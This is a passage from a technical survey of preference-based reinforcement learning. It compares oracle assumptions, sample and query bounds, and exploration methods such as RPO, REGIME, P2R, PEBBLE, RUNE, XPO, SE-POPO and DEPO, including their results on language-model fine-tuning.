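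PSPL, the algorithm in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, also keeps posteriors over the reward and the transitions. It adapts top-two Thompson sampling, which finds the best of several options by concentrating tests on the leading candidates. It starts from stored preferences that may be biased and may come from a rater of limited competence. For a fixed amount of stored data and large A, a theorem in the paper bounds the final policy's expected shortfall by order √(A/K) after K online episodes. The theorem treats policies as the "arms" of a bandit, which suggests that A counts the options in a one-step problem. Like Wu and Sun's Bayesian result, the bound depends on a prior, whereas a PAC oracle has to succeed in every environment its theorem covers.

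## How the oracle assumption changes what a theorem says

Zhan and colleagues call their reward-free oracle "mild". Schlaginhaufen and colleagues call a PAC oracle "relatively mild" and list reward-free algorithms among those with stronger guarantees. Both descriptions are accurate because each group is comparing its oracle with a different alternative.

### Mild compared with what

Zhan and colleagues' oracle only has to be accurate on average over the states that a policy visits. The alternative they have in mind is a model that is accurate at every state and action. In the five-state environment, suppose the episode continued for another step, so that the learner had to predict what follows s2. A learner that always took a2 would reach s2 once in a million episodes, so it would need about 100 million episodes to visit s2 a hundred times. It could never learn what follows s4, because s4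 can't be reached. Under the average condition, a completely wrong prediction at s2 adds at most two millionths to the error, and s4 adds nothing.

The oracle is also a mild assumption for finite and low-rank MDPs, because constructions of it already exist, but Zhan and colleagues concede that it may be too strong for linear MDPs.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues compare their PAC oracle with the exact maximization over all policies that optimistic algorithms require, and with learning algorithms whose guarantees go beyond finding one good policy for one reward. A PAC oracle is the logically weaker assumption, although the best worst-case bounds differ only by a factor of S in finite environments and have the same power of d in linear MDPs.

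The reward-free oracle is a stronger assumption about data than the oracle in RPO, but it may not meet RPO's computational requirement. RPO requires an oracle that runs in polynomial time, whereas the definition used by Zhan and colleagues doesn't limit computing time. A reward-free oracle that returns a model can meet RPO's requirement only if planning in that model is also efficient. Efficient planning is easy with finitely many states, but may not be in larger environments.

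### Three algorithms side by side

An oracle that looks undemanding can require many episodes if an algorithm calls it often or needs high accuracy from it. The table adds the oracle's episodes to those each algorithm runs itself. It covers finite environments with linear rewards and leaves out constants, logarithms, powers of H and the bounds on features and weights. In the P2R column, people compare single steps, so κ depends on the reward range of one step. The last two rows use 1,000 states, ten actions, ten features, ε = 0.1 and a reward range of 1.

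| | REGIME | P2R | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed learner | Reward-free oracle that returns a model | PAC algorithm that tolerates small reward errors | PAC oracle for every θ |
| Calls | One | One, with labels supplied during the run | One per round, plus one at the end |
| Accuracy of each call | ε/√d | ε | ε/√(κd³) |
| Preference queries | κ²d²/ε² | κ²d²/ε² | κd³/ε² |
| Environment episodes | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² | SA/ε² | SAκ²d⁶/ε⁴ |
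| Hard computation left over | Best pair among all policies | None | None outside the oracle |
| Queries, evaluated | 2.6 × 10⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁵ |
| Episodes, evaluated | 10¹⁰ | 10⁶ | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ |

P2R has the smallest bounds partly because its task is easier. It receives human feedback on individual steps, while REGIME and RPO have to learn from comparisons of whole trajectories. When P2R receives trajectory comparisons, it has to run OMLE instead, which raises the query bound to κ²d³/ε² and has no known efficient implementation.

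The paper counts only RPO's rounds, but the number of episodes follows from the accuracy RPO requires. With T rounds, RPO requires policies within 1/√T of optimal. In a finite environment, a PAC run with accuracy α takes on the order of SA/α² episodes, which is SAT when α = 1/√T. RPO makes T such runs, so the total is on the order of SAT² episodes. Substituting T = κd³/ε² gives the entry in the table.

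The substitution also reverses one of RPO's advantages. RPO's query bound grows with κ, while REGIME's grows with κ², but RPO's episode count grows with κ² and also depends on S and A. Making the accuracy target ε ten times smaller multiplies RPO's episode count by 10,000, compared with 100 for REGIME and P2R.

### What a million calls cost

RPO's theorem doesn't require a new PAC run in every round. It requires only that each call return a near-optimal policy for the reward it receives, and a reward-free oracle can do that for every call from a single dataset. Take 1,000 states, ten actions and a million rounds, so that each call needs an accuracy of 0.001. (The papers don't do this calculation. It combines their bounds, again without constants, logarithms or powers of H.)

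Fresh PAC runs cost SAT² = 10¹⁶ episodes. One reward-free run with the same accuracy costs S²AT = 10¹³. The ratio is

SAT² / (S²AT) = T/S = 1,000.

At a thousand episodes a second, a simulator would need about 317,000 years for the fresh PAC runs and about 317 years for the reward-free run. Neither is practical, but the stronger oracle needs a thousandth as many episodes, because a reward-free run uses as many episodes as S ordinary runs, while RPO needs T ordinary runs.

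Once the reward-free run is over, each call is only a planning problem. With ten steps, working backwards through the estimated model takes about HS²A = 10⁸ operations, so a million calls take about 10¹⁴ operations, or 28 hours at a billion operations a second.

RPO can reuse its exploration data because the reward-free guarantee covers all rewards at once. It draws each new reward using comparisons of trajectories from earlier policies, and it computed those policies from the same data. The example with 1,000 end states showed why a guarantee for each fixed reward wouldn't cover rewards chosen this way.

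The accuracy of 0.001 is stricter than the proof requires. In the bound on RPO's final policy, the oracle contributes an error of three times its accuracy, so an accuracy of ε/6 would use only half the permitted loss. In the regret version, an accuracy of order √(κd³/T) would leave the order of the bound unchanged. With ten features and a reward range of 1, this accuracy is 71 times looser than 1/√T and reduces both totals by a factor of about 5,000, so their ratio stays at T/S.

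Fresh PAC runs need fewer samples when there are more states than rounds. With ten features and a reward range of 1, RPO's short formula gives T = 5,086/ε² rounds, so an environment with a million states meets this condition if ε is above about 0.07.

### Why the ratio may be smaller

These formulas assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, but RPO's random rewards can be larger. A reward with a range M times as wide needs about M² times as many episodes for the same accuracy. If λ = 1, the earliest draws are about √κ·d long, or 23 in this example. A reward-free run accurate enough for those draws would need 509 times as many episodes, which would reduce its advantage from a factor of 1,000 to about 2.

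The oracle probably doesn't have to be that accurate. RPO's proof uses only the average of the oracle's errors over the rounds, and the draws become less spread out as comparisons accumulate. If the comparisons cover all feature directions evenly, most draws in the regret version end up close to the estimated θ, which has ordinary length, and the ratio stays near 1,000.

In the version that centres its draws at zero, the draws shrink towards zero, and a policy within 0.001 of optimal is easy to find when the reward is tiny. Under the same assumption of even coverage, a draw's squared length in round t is about κd³/(λd + t), and the fresh PAC runs total about 6 × 10¹⁴ episodes instead of 10¹⁶. The reward-free run then uses about 60 times fewer episodes than the fresh runs, instead of 1,000 times fewer.

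A sensible PAC learner would also keep its data between calls. Before exploring for a new reward, it could check whether the transitions it has already recorded are enough to find a good policy. If its error bounds hold for every reward, as BPI-UCRL's do, each additional episode reduces the same uncertainty that RF-UCRL tracks, so the total number of episodes over all calls should be of the same order as in one reward-free run. But such a learner is effectively a reward-free oracle, except that it delays exploring each region until some reward makes that region relevant.

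The batched version of RPO allows exploration to be reused under a weaker guarantee. It draws all the rewards in a batch from a distribution fixed when the batch begins, so the learner can draw a million rewards in advance and explore once for the whole list. By Chen and Zhang's bound for M known rewards, this takes on the order of SAT·log T episodes. With ten features, λ = 2, unit-length features and C = 1, there are at most 156 batches. The total is about 2 × 10¹³ episodes, close to the number needed for the full reward-free run. Batching the oracle calls reduces how often the learner has to explore but not how many policies it has to compute. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues leave open whether RPO could work with fewer calls.

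Linear rewards weaken the requirement in another way, and this time the result favours reuse. RPO only ever asks about weighted sums of d known features. The bound by Wu, Braverman and Yang for that family has a factor of min(d, S) where the full reward-free bound has S. With ten features, one run that covers every θ costs 10¹¹ episodes. (Their theorem assumes the same transition probabilities at every step.)

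| How the oracle serves a million calls | Formula | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| A new PAC run for each call | SAT² | 10¹⁶ |
| One exploration phase per batch, for a fixed list | 156·SAT·log T | 2 × 10¹³ |
| One run for every reward function | S²AT | 10¹³ |
| One run for every weighted sum of ten features | dSAT | 10¹¹ |

The constants omitted from these formulas could easily be larger than some of the differences between the rows. RF-Express's bound, for instance, has a constant of over two million. Still, the comparison shows that a weaker assumption does not necessarily mean less exploration. RPO's theorem is more general because it holds with any PAC oracle, but in a finite environment the oracle that needs the least exploration may be a reward-free one.

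### A comparison that mixes two counts

In discussing the final policy's accuracy, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues compare RPO's figure of κd³/ε² with κ²d³/ε² for P2R and (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² for REGIME. The figures for RPO and P2R are numbers of preference queries, since RPO makes one query per round. The figure for REGIME is the number of trajectory pairs, including the exploration inside its oracle. Zhan and colleagues list REGIME's query bound separately as κ²d²/ε².

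The difference is large when there are many states. With 1,000 states, ten actions, ten features, ε = 0.1 and a reward range of 1, the printed formulas give 5.1 × 10⁵ for RPO and 10¹⁰ for REGIME, so RPO appears about 20,000 times more efficient. But REGIME needs half as many queries as RPO. It also needs fewer episodes when RPO's oracle is included, 10¹⁰ compared with 2.6 × 10¹⁵ for RPO with fresh PAC runs.

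Schlaginhaufen and colleagues nonetheless compare the query bounds correctly in their text. They say that RPO improves the dependence on κ but has one more factor of d than REGIME. They also point out that REGIME relies on an intractable search. But a reader who looks only at the formulas would wrongly conclude that RPO has removed S and A from the problem, because they are hidden in its oracle.

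Giving RPO a reward-free oracle makes the comparison more even. At the looser accuracy that the proof allows, exploration takes on the order of S²A/ε² episodes, or 10⁹ in this example, and the comparisons add about a million trajectories. The combination also avoids REGIME's search over pairs of policies, but its query bound is larger when κ is smaller than d. No new theorem is needed, because a reward-free oracle with an efficient planner satisfies RPO's existing assumption.

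### Whether RLHF is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues conclude that existing methods can solve preference-based problems "with small or no extra costs". Their theorem about P2R is conditional, so it does not establish the broader claim that RLHF is no harder than standard reinforcement learning. If an algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy from slightly inaccurate rewards in C episodes, then P2R lets it do so from preferences in the same C episodes, plus a bounded number of queries.

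The theorem therefore shows that replacing rewards with preferences doesn't increase the number of episodes needed, but it doesn't show that either problem is easy. If ordinary reinforcement learning needs 10³⁵ episodes in an environment whose states are images, P2R needs 10³⁵ too.

Any lower bound on the number of episodes that ordinary reinforcement learning needs also applies to RLHF with the same reward. As Wang and colleagues observe, anyone who has the rewards can reconstruct the preferences. A learner that sees exact rewards can therefore run any RLHF algorithm by answering its comparison queries at random with the Bradley–Terry probabilities. In a finite environment with comparisons of single steps, the two problems need the same number of episodes up to constant and logarithmic factors.

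The meaning of "standard" matters more when people compare trajectories, because the theorem then applies only to algorithms that learn from one total reward per episode. RLHF with trajectory comparisons is no harder than learning from these totals, but it can be far harder than learning from a reward at each step, as in the two-step problem of Chen, Jia and colleagues.

In 2026, Mao, Fan and colleagues proved regret of order √T for trajectory preferences with general function approximation in *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL*. They didn't use a reduction, but an algorithm designed for such feedback. They argue that earlier analyses didn't deal with two difficulties together, that people judge whole outcomes and that they only compare them. With this regret, the average loss shrinks as 1/√T, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. However, the factor multiplying √T can still be large, and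 it must be exponential in d in any bound that covers the problem of Chen, Jia and colleagues.

The number of human answers needed is counted separately, since ordinary reinforcement learning needs none. So "no harder" is a claim about the number of episodes, and it assumes that people will answer every question put to them through the interface.

### Whether labels depend only on the reward

Zhan and colleagues write that the amount of human feedback needed depends only on the structural complexity of the reward function, "regardless of the underlying transition model". Their query bound indeed contains neither S nor A. This result is substantive because LPbRL's bound contains both, as does P-OMLE's in a finite environment.

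The bound also depends on the episode length H. It includes a factor of λH⁴, and λ must be at least 4H if each step's features have length at most 1. With λ = 4H, this factor is 4H⁵, or 400,000 for ten steps, which raises the bound in the example above from 2.6 × 10⁵ queries to about 10¹¹, before logarithms. Episode length is determined by the task, not by the reward's dimension. Longer episodes can also widen the reward range, and κ grows exponentially with that range.

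The independence from S and A also requires the oracle to have done its work. If the model is too inaccurate, more labels won't repair it. Suppose that people's answers have revealed θ exactly, but the model's error ε′ is 0.01 instead of the much smaller value that the theorem requires. With ten steps, the simulation argument then allows a loss of up to 55 × 0.01 = 0.55, however many labels people provide. (In the text after their theorem, Zhan and colleagues give a looser requirement for ε′, with H² where the theorem has √(H⁵d·log N). For ten steps, ten features and log N = 25, the theorem's version is 50 times stricter and so takes about 2,500 times as many exploration episodes.)

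P2R supports a similar claim with a different qualification. When it runs GOLF, its bound on the number of labels grows with the environment's Bellman–eluder dimension, so two people with the same reward might have to answer different numbers of questions if their environments differ.

For a fixed episode length and reward range, the number of labels needn't grow with the number of states if the reward has few features and exploration uses separate, unlabeled episodes. REGIME needs on the order of S²Ad/ε² of these episodes. This is a good trade when episodes are easy to simulate and human time is scarce, but it may be a poor one on a physical robot, where every episode takes time and causes wear.

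### Whether the algorithm is tractable

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues describe RPO as tractable, in contrast with optimistic algorithms. Outside the oracle, each round involves drawing a normal vector, running two policies and fitting a logistic regression, all of which are easy. RPO therefore runs in polynomial time if the oracle does, provided the polynomial can include powers of κ. The theorem thus removes one specific obstacle, the search for a policy that maximises an exploration bonus.

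An efficient oracle does not remove REGIME's obstacle, which is the search for the best pair of policies. With 1,000 states, ten actions and ten steps, there are 10^10,000 deterministic policies, and even more pairs. REGIME can therefore lack a feasible way to choose the comparisons even when it needs only a modest number of episodes. RPO with fresh PAC runs has feasible steps but needs far too many episodes. At a thousand episodes a second, the totals in the table would take about four months to simulate for REGIME and about 82,000 years for RPO.

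Whether the oracle runs in polynomial time depends on the environment. Efficient PAC algorithms exist for finite environments and for linear MDPs with finitely many actions, but the general algorithms for environments with a low Bellman–eluder dimension are not known to be efficient. RPO's theorem still holds in those environments, but it doesn't make an inefficient PAC algorithm efficient. No oracle of the required kind exists for the problems that Chen, Modi and colleagues proved intractable even with a known reward.

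Wu and Sun's PR-LSVI does not assume a reward-free exploration oracle. Its guarantees include the exploration, so "tractable" describes the whole algorithm, but they cover only linear MDPs, and the regret bound is much larger.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues acknowledge that calling a learning algorithm in every round can cause long delays, especially when the states are continuous. A single reward-free run would replace most of those learning runs with planning, but the hard part would then be building an oracle whose exploration is sufficient for every reward.

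## Whether practical training methods meet either assumption

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues ran RPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as its oracle. PPO is a standard method for training simulated robots and language models, and they call it a common choice of oracle in practice. But RPO's theorem needs a PAC oracle, and PPO has no PAC guarantee for environments where the reward is hard to reach.

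### Where PPO gets stuck

PPO runs its current policy for a batch of episodes. It then raises the probability of actions that earned more reward than expected and lowers the probability of the others, with a limit on how far one update can move the policy. It discards the batch and starts again with the new policy. PPO therefore learns about the environment only from states its current policy already visits.

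As an illustration not taken from the papers, suppose the environment is a chain of 50 positions. At each position, one of two actions moves the learner forward and the other sends it to a dead end for the rest of the episode. The only reward is 1 for the right action at the last position. A policy that acts at random gets this reward about once in 10¹⁵ episodes. Until then every episode returns 0, so no action looks better than any other and PPO has nothing to reinforce. Many implementations add a small bonus for acting randomly, but this doesn't help here because random actions almost never reach the reward.

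A learner that knew the transitions were deterministic, and recorded which actions led to the dead end, would reach the reward within 51 episodes. Without that knowledge, the formula for one known reward, H³SA/ε², gives about 1.3 × 10⁹ episodes at ε = 0.1, which is nearly a million times smaller than 10¹⁵. This number grows polynomially with the length of the chain, whereas PPO's waiting time doubles with every extra position. A PAC guarantee must hold in every environment of its class, so these chains rule one out for PPO.

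PPO often works very well in tasks where random behaviour already earns varying amounts of reward. But when PPO fails within RPO, the failure could go unnoticed. Suppose one feature records success at the end of the chain, and no other feature varies along the way. No comparison has tested this feature, so RPO's random draws keep giving it large weights, as they should. PPO then returns a policy that never reaches the end, so the next comparison again contains no information about the feature. BPI-UCRL would keep exploring until its error bound was small enough, whereas PPO stops after a number of updates chosen by the user.

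PPO isn't reward-free either. It uses the reward in every update, so its episodes come mostly from policies that this reward favours, and a new reward requires new episodes. A policy-gradient method can still plan for a reward-free oracle, as in Jin and colleagues' analysis, but only after exploration has collected data with the necessary coverage.

### RPO on a balancing task

The experiment used Isaac-Cartpole, a simulated task in Nvidia's Isaac Lab in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues generated the preferences from the task's built-in reward. Each run had 30 rounds. In each round, PPO took 30 update steps on the randomly drawn reward, and RPO then compared five trajectories from the resulting policy with five from the comparison policy. They repeated every run with ten random seeds.

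A run therefore used at most 150 preference queries. All the versions of RPO earned about as much true reward as PPO trained on the true reward, which PPO looked up 4,915,200 times. The version that collects pairs in batches and selects the informative ones scored highest and needed the fewest queries, a saving the paper plots but doesn't state as a number. With the random draws centred at zero, the final policies were also competitive, although the intermediate policies were poor, as the theory predicts.

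The comparison between 150 and 4.9 million leaves out environment data. The larger number is 24 × 4,096 × 50. If the 50 counts PPO steps, and RPO's PPO steps were the same size, RPO's 900 steps per run collected about 88 million time steps of environment data, 18 times as much as the baseline. The paper doesn't report this total, but it would fit the theory, in which RPO uses fewer labels but more episodes.

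The experiment also departed from the theorem in two ways. It used thirty PPO steps, which carry no guarantee of accuracy, and it set the spread of the random draws in round t to 0.01 + max(1, log t), which contains neither κ nor the number of features. Its success suggests that the method can work without the theorem's constants, but it isn't evidence that PPO satisfies the theorem's assumption.

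Cartpole can't test that assumption, because an untrained policy drops the pole sooner in some episodes than in others, and PPO can learn from the difference straight away. A chain like the one above would test it. The experiment also didn't include a reward-free oracle, so it can't show whether one long exploration phase would have been more efficient than 30 separate training runs. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only simple control with synthetic feedback. They also leave open "whether reward-free oracles can be successfully implemented", since practical reinforcement learning relies mostly on policy optimisation.

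### Exploring before anyone gives feedback

Some practical methods for preference learning do include a reward-free exploration phase. *PEBBLE* (2021) addresses the problem that an untrained policy acts at random, so it covers the states poorly and gives a person no coherent behaviour to judge. Its algorithm therefore begins with unsupervised pre-training, in which the policy pursues only an intrinsic reward for varied experience, without human feedback. It then alternates between learning a reward model from people's preferences and improving the policy using that model.

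The algorithm also stores its past transitions, which PPO would discard. Whenever the reward model changes, the algorithm relabels them with the new rewards and continues to learn from them. This resembles a reward-free oracle, since data collected before anyone has expressed a preference can be used to train a policy on rewards learned later.

Pre-training in *PEBBLE* resembles reward-free exploration but lacks its guarantee. It is meant only to make the first queries informative. If it misses a region, the later stages can still reach it, provided the learned reward leads the policy there. REGIME can't recover in this way because it doesn't explore again after its oracle has finished.

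Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, added a different kind of exploration to PEBBLE. Their method, RUNE, trains three reward models on the same preferences from different random starting points. The policy then maximises

mean of the three predictions + w × their standard deviation,

where the weight w shrinks as training goes on. Suppose the models all predict 0.5 for one action, and predict 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 for another. The second action has a lower mean, 0.4, but a standard deviation of about 0.245. With w = 1 it scores 0.645 and wins, and with w = 0.2 it scores 0.449 and loses.

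RUNE's bonus isn't reward-free, because it depends on people's earlier answers. It leads the policy to states where those answers leave the reward uncertain, much as RPO's random draws do. Liang and colleagues compared it with three bonuses that ignore feedback: one for states far from those already visited, one for disagreement among several learned transition models, and one for errors in a single model's predictions. Disagreement among transition models is the closest of these to RF-UCRL's error bound, but it isn't proven to bound the error, since neural networks can all make the same wrong prediction.

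The tests used robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with a scripted teacher that always preferred the segment with more true reward. All the exploration bonuses helped PEBBLE learn from fewer environment steps, and RUNE helped most. The table gives final success rates as means and standard deviations over five runs.

| Task | Preference queries | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
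| Drawer open | 10,000 | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1 ± 0 |
| Drawer open | 5,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Sweep into | 10,000 | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 1 ± 0 |
| Sweep into | 5,000 | 0.8 ± 0.08 | 0.9 ± 0.14 |
| Door unlock | 5,000 | 0.66 ± 0.42 | 0.8 ± 0.4 |
| Door unlock | 2,500 | 0.64 ± 0.45 | 0.8 ± 0.4 |
| Door open | 4,000 | 1 ± 0 | 1 ± 0 |
| Door open | 2,000 | 0.9 ± 0.2 | 1 ± 0 |

Most of the differences are in the same direction, but five runs is a small sample. Four complete successes and one complete failure would give a result of 0.8 ± 0.4, so a single run may account for the gap on "sweep into" with 10,000 queries. If the advantage is real, a plausible explanation is that each robot had only one goal, and exploring for every possible reward wastes effort on regions irrelevant to that goal, as RF-UCRL did in the corridor experiment.

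### Language models have no transitions to learn

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) treats this as an MDP in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far and an action adds one token to the end. This transition rule is known exactly, so the learner has no dynamics to estimate.

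Most of the statistical gap between the two oracles therefore disappears, because the extra factor of S in the reward-free bound came from estimating transitions. REGIME's oracle would only have to supply the distribution of prompts, which the learner can sample. Once someone specifies a reward function, the learner can work out the reward of any response without running anything. (Xie and colleagues don't discuss reward-free oracles. This follows from the definitions.)

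The remaining difficulty is search. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so no method can check them all even for a known reward. When the reward is unknown, the learner also has to find responses worth showing to people.

In practice, training starts from a reference model π_ref and penalises the new model for moving away from it. The objective is to maximise the average of

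r(τ) − β·log( π(τ)/π_ref(τ) ),

where β is now the strength of the penalty. For every response τ to a given prompt, the best policy π* satisfies

β·log( π*(τ)/π_ref(τ) ) = r(τ) − V*,

where V* is the best achievable value of the objective for that prompt. A policy's probabilities therefore imply a reward, up to a constant. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) exploits this by running the usual logistic regression on people's answers with the left-hand side in place of the reward, so it needs no separate reward model. Online DPO repeats the process. It samples two responses from the current model, asks which is better and refits.

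Online DPO discovers a new kind of response only if the current model produces one. Xie and colleagues prove that this can fail even with a single step and two actions. For any β below about 0.087, they construct a reference model that rarely picks the better action. With constant probability, online DPO then stays at least 1/8 below the best achievable objective value for the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005. They add that RLHF with PPO fails for the same reason, though their proof covers only versions of DPO.

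REGIME and RPO would both solve this problem easily. REGIME would compare the two actions immediately, and each action would score higher in about half of RPO's zero-centred draws. But both algorithms rely on being able to find the best response for any given reward or score. That is easy with two actions, but it is the hard part with 10⁵⁰⁰ responses, so a PAC oracle for a language model is in effect an optimisation oracle.

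### A bonus for unfamiliar responses

The algorithm that Xie and colleagues propose, XPO, changes one line of online DPO. It draws one response of each pair from the current model and the other from the reference model, and it adds

α × the sum of log π(τ̃) over all the reference responses τ̃ drawn so far

to the loss it minimises. The new term pushes down the probability of familiar responses, which leaves more for the rest. It also amounts to optimism. For a response with a given reward, the formula for the best policy implies V* = r(τ̃) − β·log(π(τ̃)/π_ref(τ̃)), so halving π(τ̃) raises the implied value by β·log 2. The policy then acts as though better responses existed somewhere else, and it keeps looking until people's answers contradict this.

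Up to logarithms, XPO comes within ε of the best objective after a number of comparisons of order

C_cov·(V_max + R)²·e^(4R)·log|Π|/ε².

Here R is the reward range, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, V_max bounds the size of their implied rewards, and C_cov is the coverability coefficient for whole responses. In the two-action problem, C_cov is at most 2, because a fair coin picks each action at least half as often as any policy does. The reference model might pick the better action a million times less often than the coin does. XPO's bound depends on C_cov and not on the reference model's coverage, so it can be small where online DPO needs exponentially many rounds.

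However, the factor e^(4R) grows quickly, reaching 4.9 × 10⁸ at a reward range of R = 5. For large R it is roughly κ⁴, whereas REGIME's bound on queries contains κ² and RPO's contains κ.

The theorem also assumes that XPO minimises its loss exactly. Xie and colleagues note that the bonus makes this problem non-convex even for simple policies, and they expect it to become harder as β shrinks. Unlike earlier optimistic methods, XPO has a loss that works with standard software for training language models. The number of comparisons it needs therefore doesn't depend on the reference model's coverage, but its computing time still may. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) examines the base model's computational role in exploration. In one of its proofs, the error is small only when the number of samples is large compared with the square of a coverage coefficient,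 so ten times worse coverage requires a hundred times as many samples.

### Choosing the other response

XPO always uses the reference model as the opponent. SE-POPO, a 2025 algorithm by Chen and colleagues, avoids the exponential factor by replacing the opponent about R times, each time with a better policy.

The reason is a property of the logistic curve. If a response's reward exceeds its opponent's by at most 1, its shortfall in reward relative to the best response is at most 20R times its shortfall in win rate, and win rates are easy to estimate. This bound fails against a much weaker opponent. But the best response almost always beats such an opponent, so a policy that nearly matches the best response's win rate must be better than the opponent by some constant amount. That policy can then become the next opponent, and after about R replacements the opponent is good enough for the bound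 to hold.

The number of comparisons is of order d·R⁷·log|ℛ|/ε², where |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions. At a reward range of 5, R⁷ is 78,125, compared with 4.9 × 10⁸ for e^(4R). At a range of 10, the figures are 10⁷ and 2.4 × 10¹⁷. The main theorem also assumes that each preference probability is linear in d known features, though Chen and colleagues extend the result to a more general measure of complexity.

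Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both responses from the current model can stop exploration when β is small. Chen and colleagues compared this method with drawing one response from the reference model, using ordinary DPO, and found that drawing both from the current model worked better. Between the second and third rounds, the average reward rose from −3.35 to −0.02 when both responses came from the current model, but only from −4.09 to −2.63 when one came from the reference model. (Their table appears to swap the two third-round figures, so the order here follows their text and main results.) The warning concerns a worst case, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained for three rounds may be far from it.

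*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead bases the bonus on past comparisons. Its method, DEPO, represents each response as 512 numbers by averaging a frozen model's internal activations over the response and applying a random projection. It then scores pairs of responses much as REGIME scores pairs of policies, giving higher scores to differences that earlier comparisons have rarely tested. DEPO includes this score in the training loss, which is feasible for a language model, but unlike REGIME, it does not maximise the score exactly.

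Their theorem supports the method less than it appears to. It bounds the shortfall in win rate over T rounds. Without further assumptions, the cost of exploration is of order d√T, times a factor exponential in the size of the reward parameter. If the comparisons test every direction with average strength at least γ, this becomes √(dT/γ) plus a term that doesn't grow with T, with the same exponential factor. But Zhang and colleagues also assume that feature differences have length at most 1, and this forces γ to be at most 1/d. Then √(dT/γ) is at least d√T, so the second bound is no better than the first. (This calculation isn't in the paper.)

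One of their measurements has a similar problem. They report an effective dimension of 81% of the maximum for DEPO's comparisons and 73% for DPO's. But they also report that the ten strongest directions account for 59% of the total, which by their own formula would limit the effective dimension to 29 of the 512, or less than 6%.

All three papers report fine-tuning 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models for three rounds, with another model in place of the human judge. The table gives the results on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that reports a win rate in per cent, adjusted for response length. The setups differ, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

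| Method | Xie and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.08 | 10.20 | 10.22 |
| DPO without a bonus | 27.33 | 36.10 | 36.14 |
| XPO | 29.35 | 38.23 | 38.23 |
| SE-POPO or POPO | | 40.12 | 40.13 |
| DEPO | | | 41.56 |

Each new method gains one or two points. Xie and colleagues caution that win rates can differ by 3 to 4 points between training runs with different random seeds, so no single gap in their column is strong evidence of a difference. The same order appears in the other two columns, but these may not be independent, because their baseline figures agree to within 0.04 points, much closer than separate training runs would probably come. Most of the improvement over the starting model comes from online DPO itself, without any deliberate exploration.

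The gains may be larger where good responses are rare. Zhang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model, labelling whichever of two programs passed more tests as the preferred one. The original model solved 3.8% of medium-difficulty problems. DPO raised this to 14.5%, XPO to 15.2% and DEPO to 18.8%. On hard problems, the trained models' scores ranged only from 8.7% to 9.7%. Zhang and colleagues give no error margins for these figures.

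### Agents with unknown transitions

The argument that a language model has no dynamics to learn applies to a single response. When an agent searches the web, runs commands or talks to a customer, the effect of adding a token to its own message is still known, but the reply from the website, computer or customer is not. That reply becomes part of the next state.

The two oracles then differ again, as in the hallway example. An agent that has learned to book flights for one user has little data about what happens after a click on a hotel site, so its data won't support planning for a user who wants a room. A reward-free oracle would have to explore every site a user might care about.

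XPO's theorem covers part of this case. It allows transitions that the learner doesn't know, as long as they are deterministic, such as a program that always gives the same output for the same input. Its bound then depends on coverage of whole trajectories, which can be much harder to achieve than coverage of individual states. (For a single response by a language model the two are the same, because the state already contains all the text so far.)

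DPO breaks down when transitions are random because, as Xie and colleagues note, the formula linking a policy's probabilities to rewards no longer holds for each trajectory. Suppose an agent can only send a request, which succeeds half the time and earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Every policy sends the request with probability 1, so the side of the formula with the policy's probabilities is always 0, while the side with the rewards is 0.5 after a success and −0.5 after a failure. People will prefer the successful trajectory, and DPO will treat that preference as a result of the agent's choices, although the trajectories differed only by luck.

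Chen and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work. The theorems for RPO and REGIME do allow random transitions, but each requires an oracle for the agent's environment. In practice, RPO's oracle would probably be PPO again.
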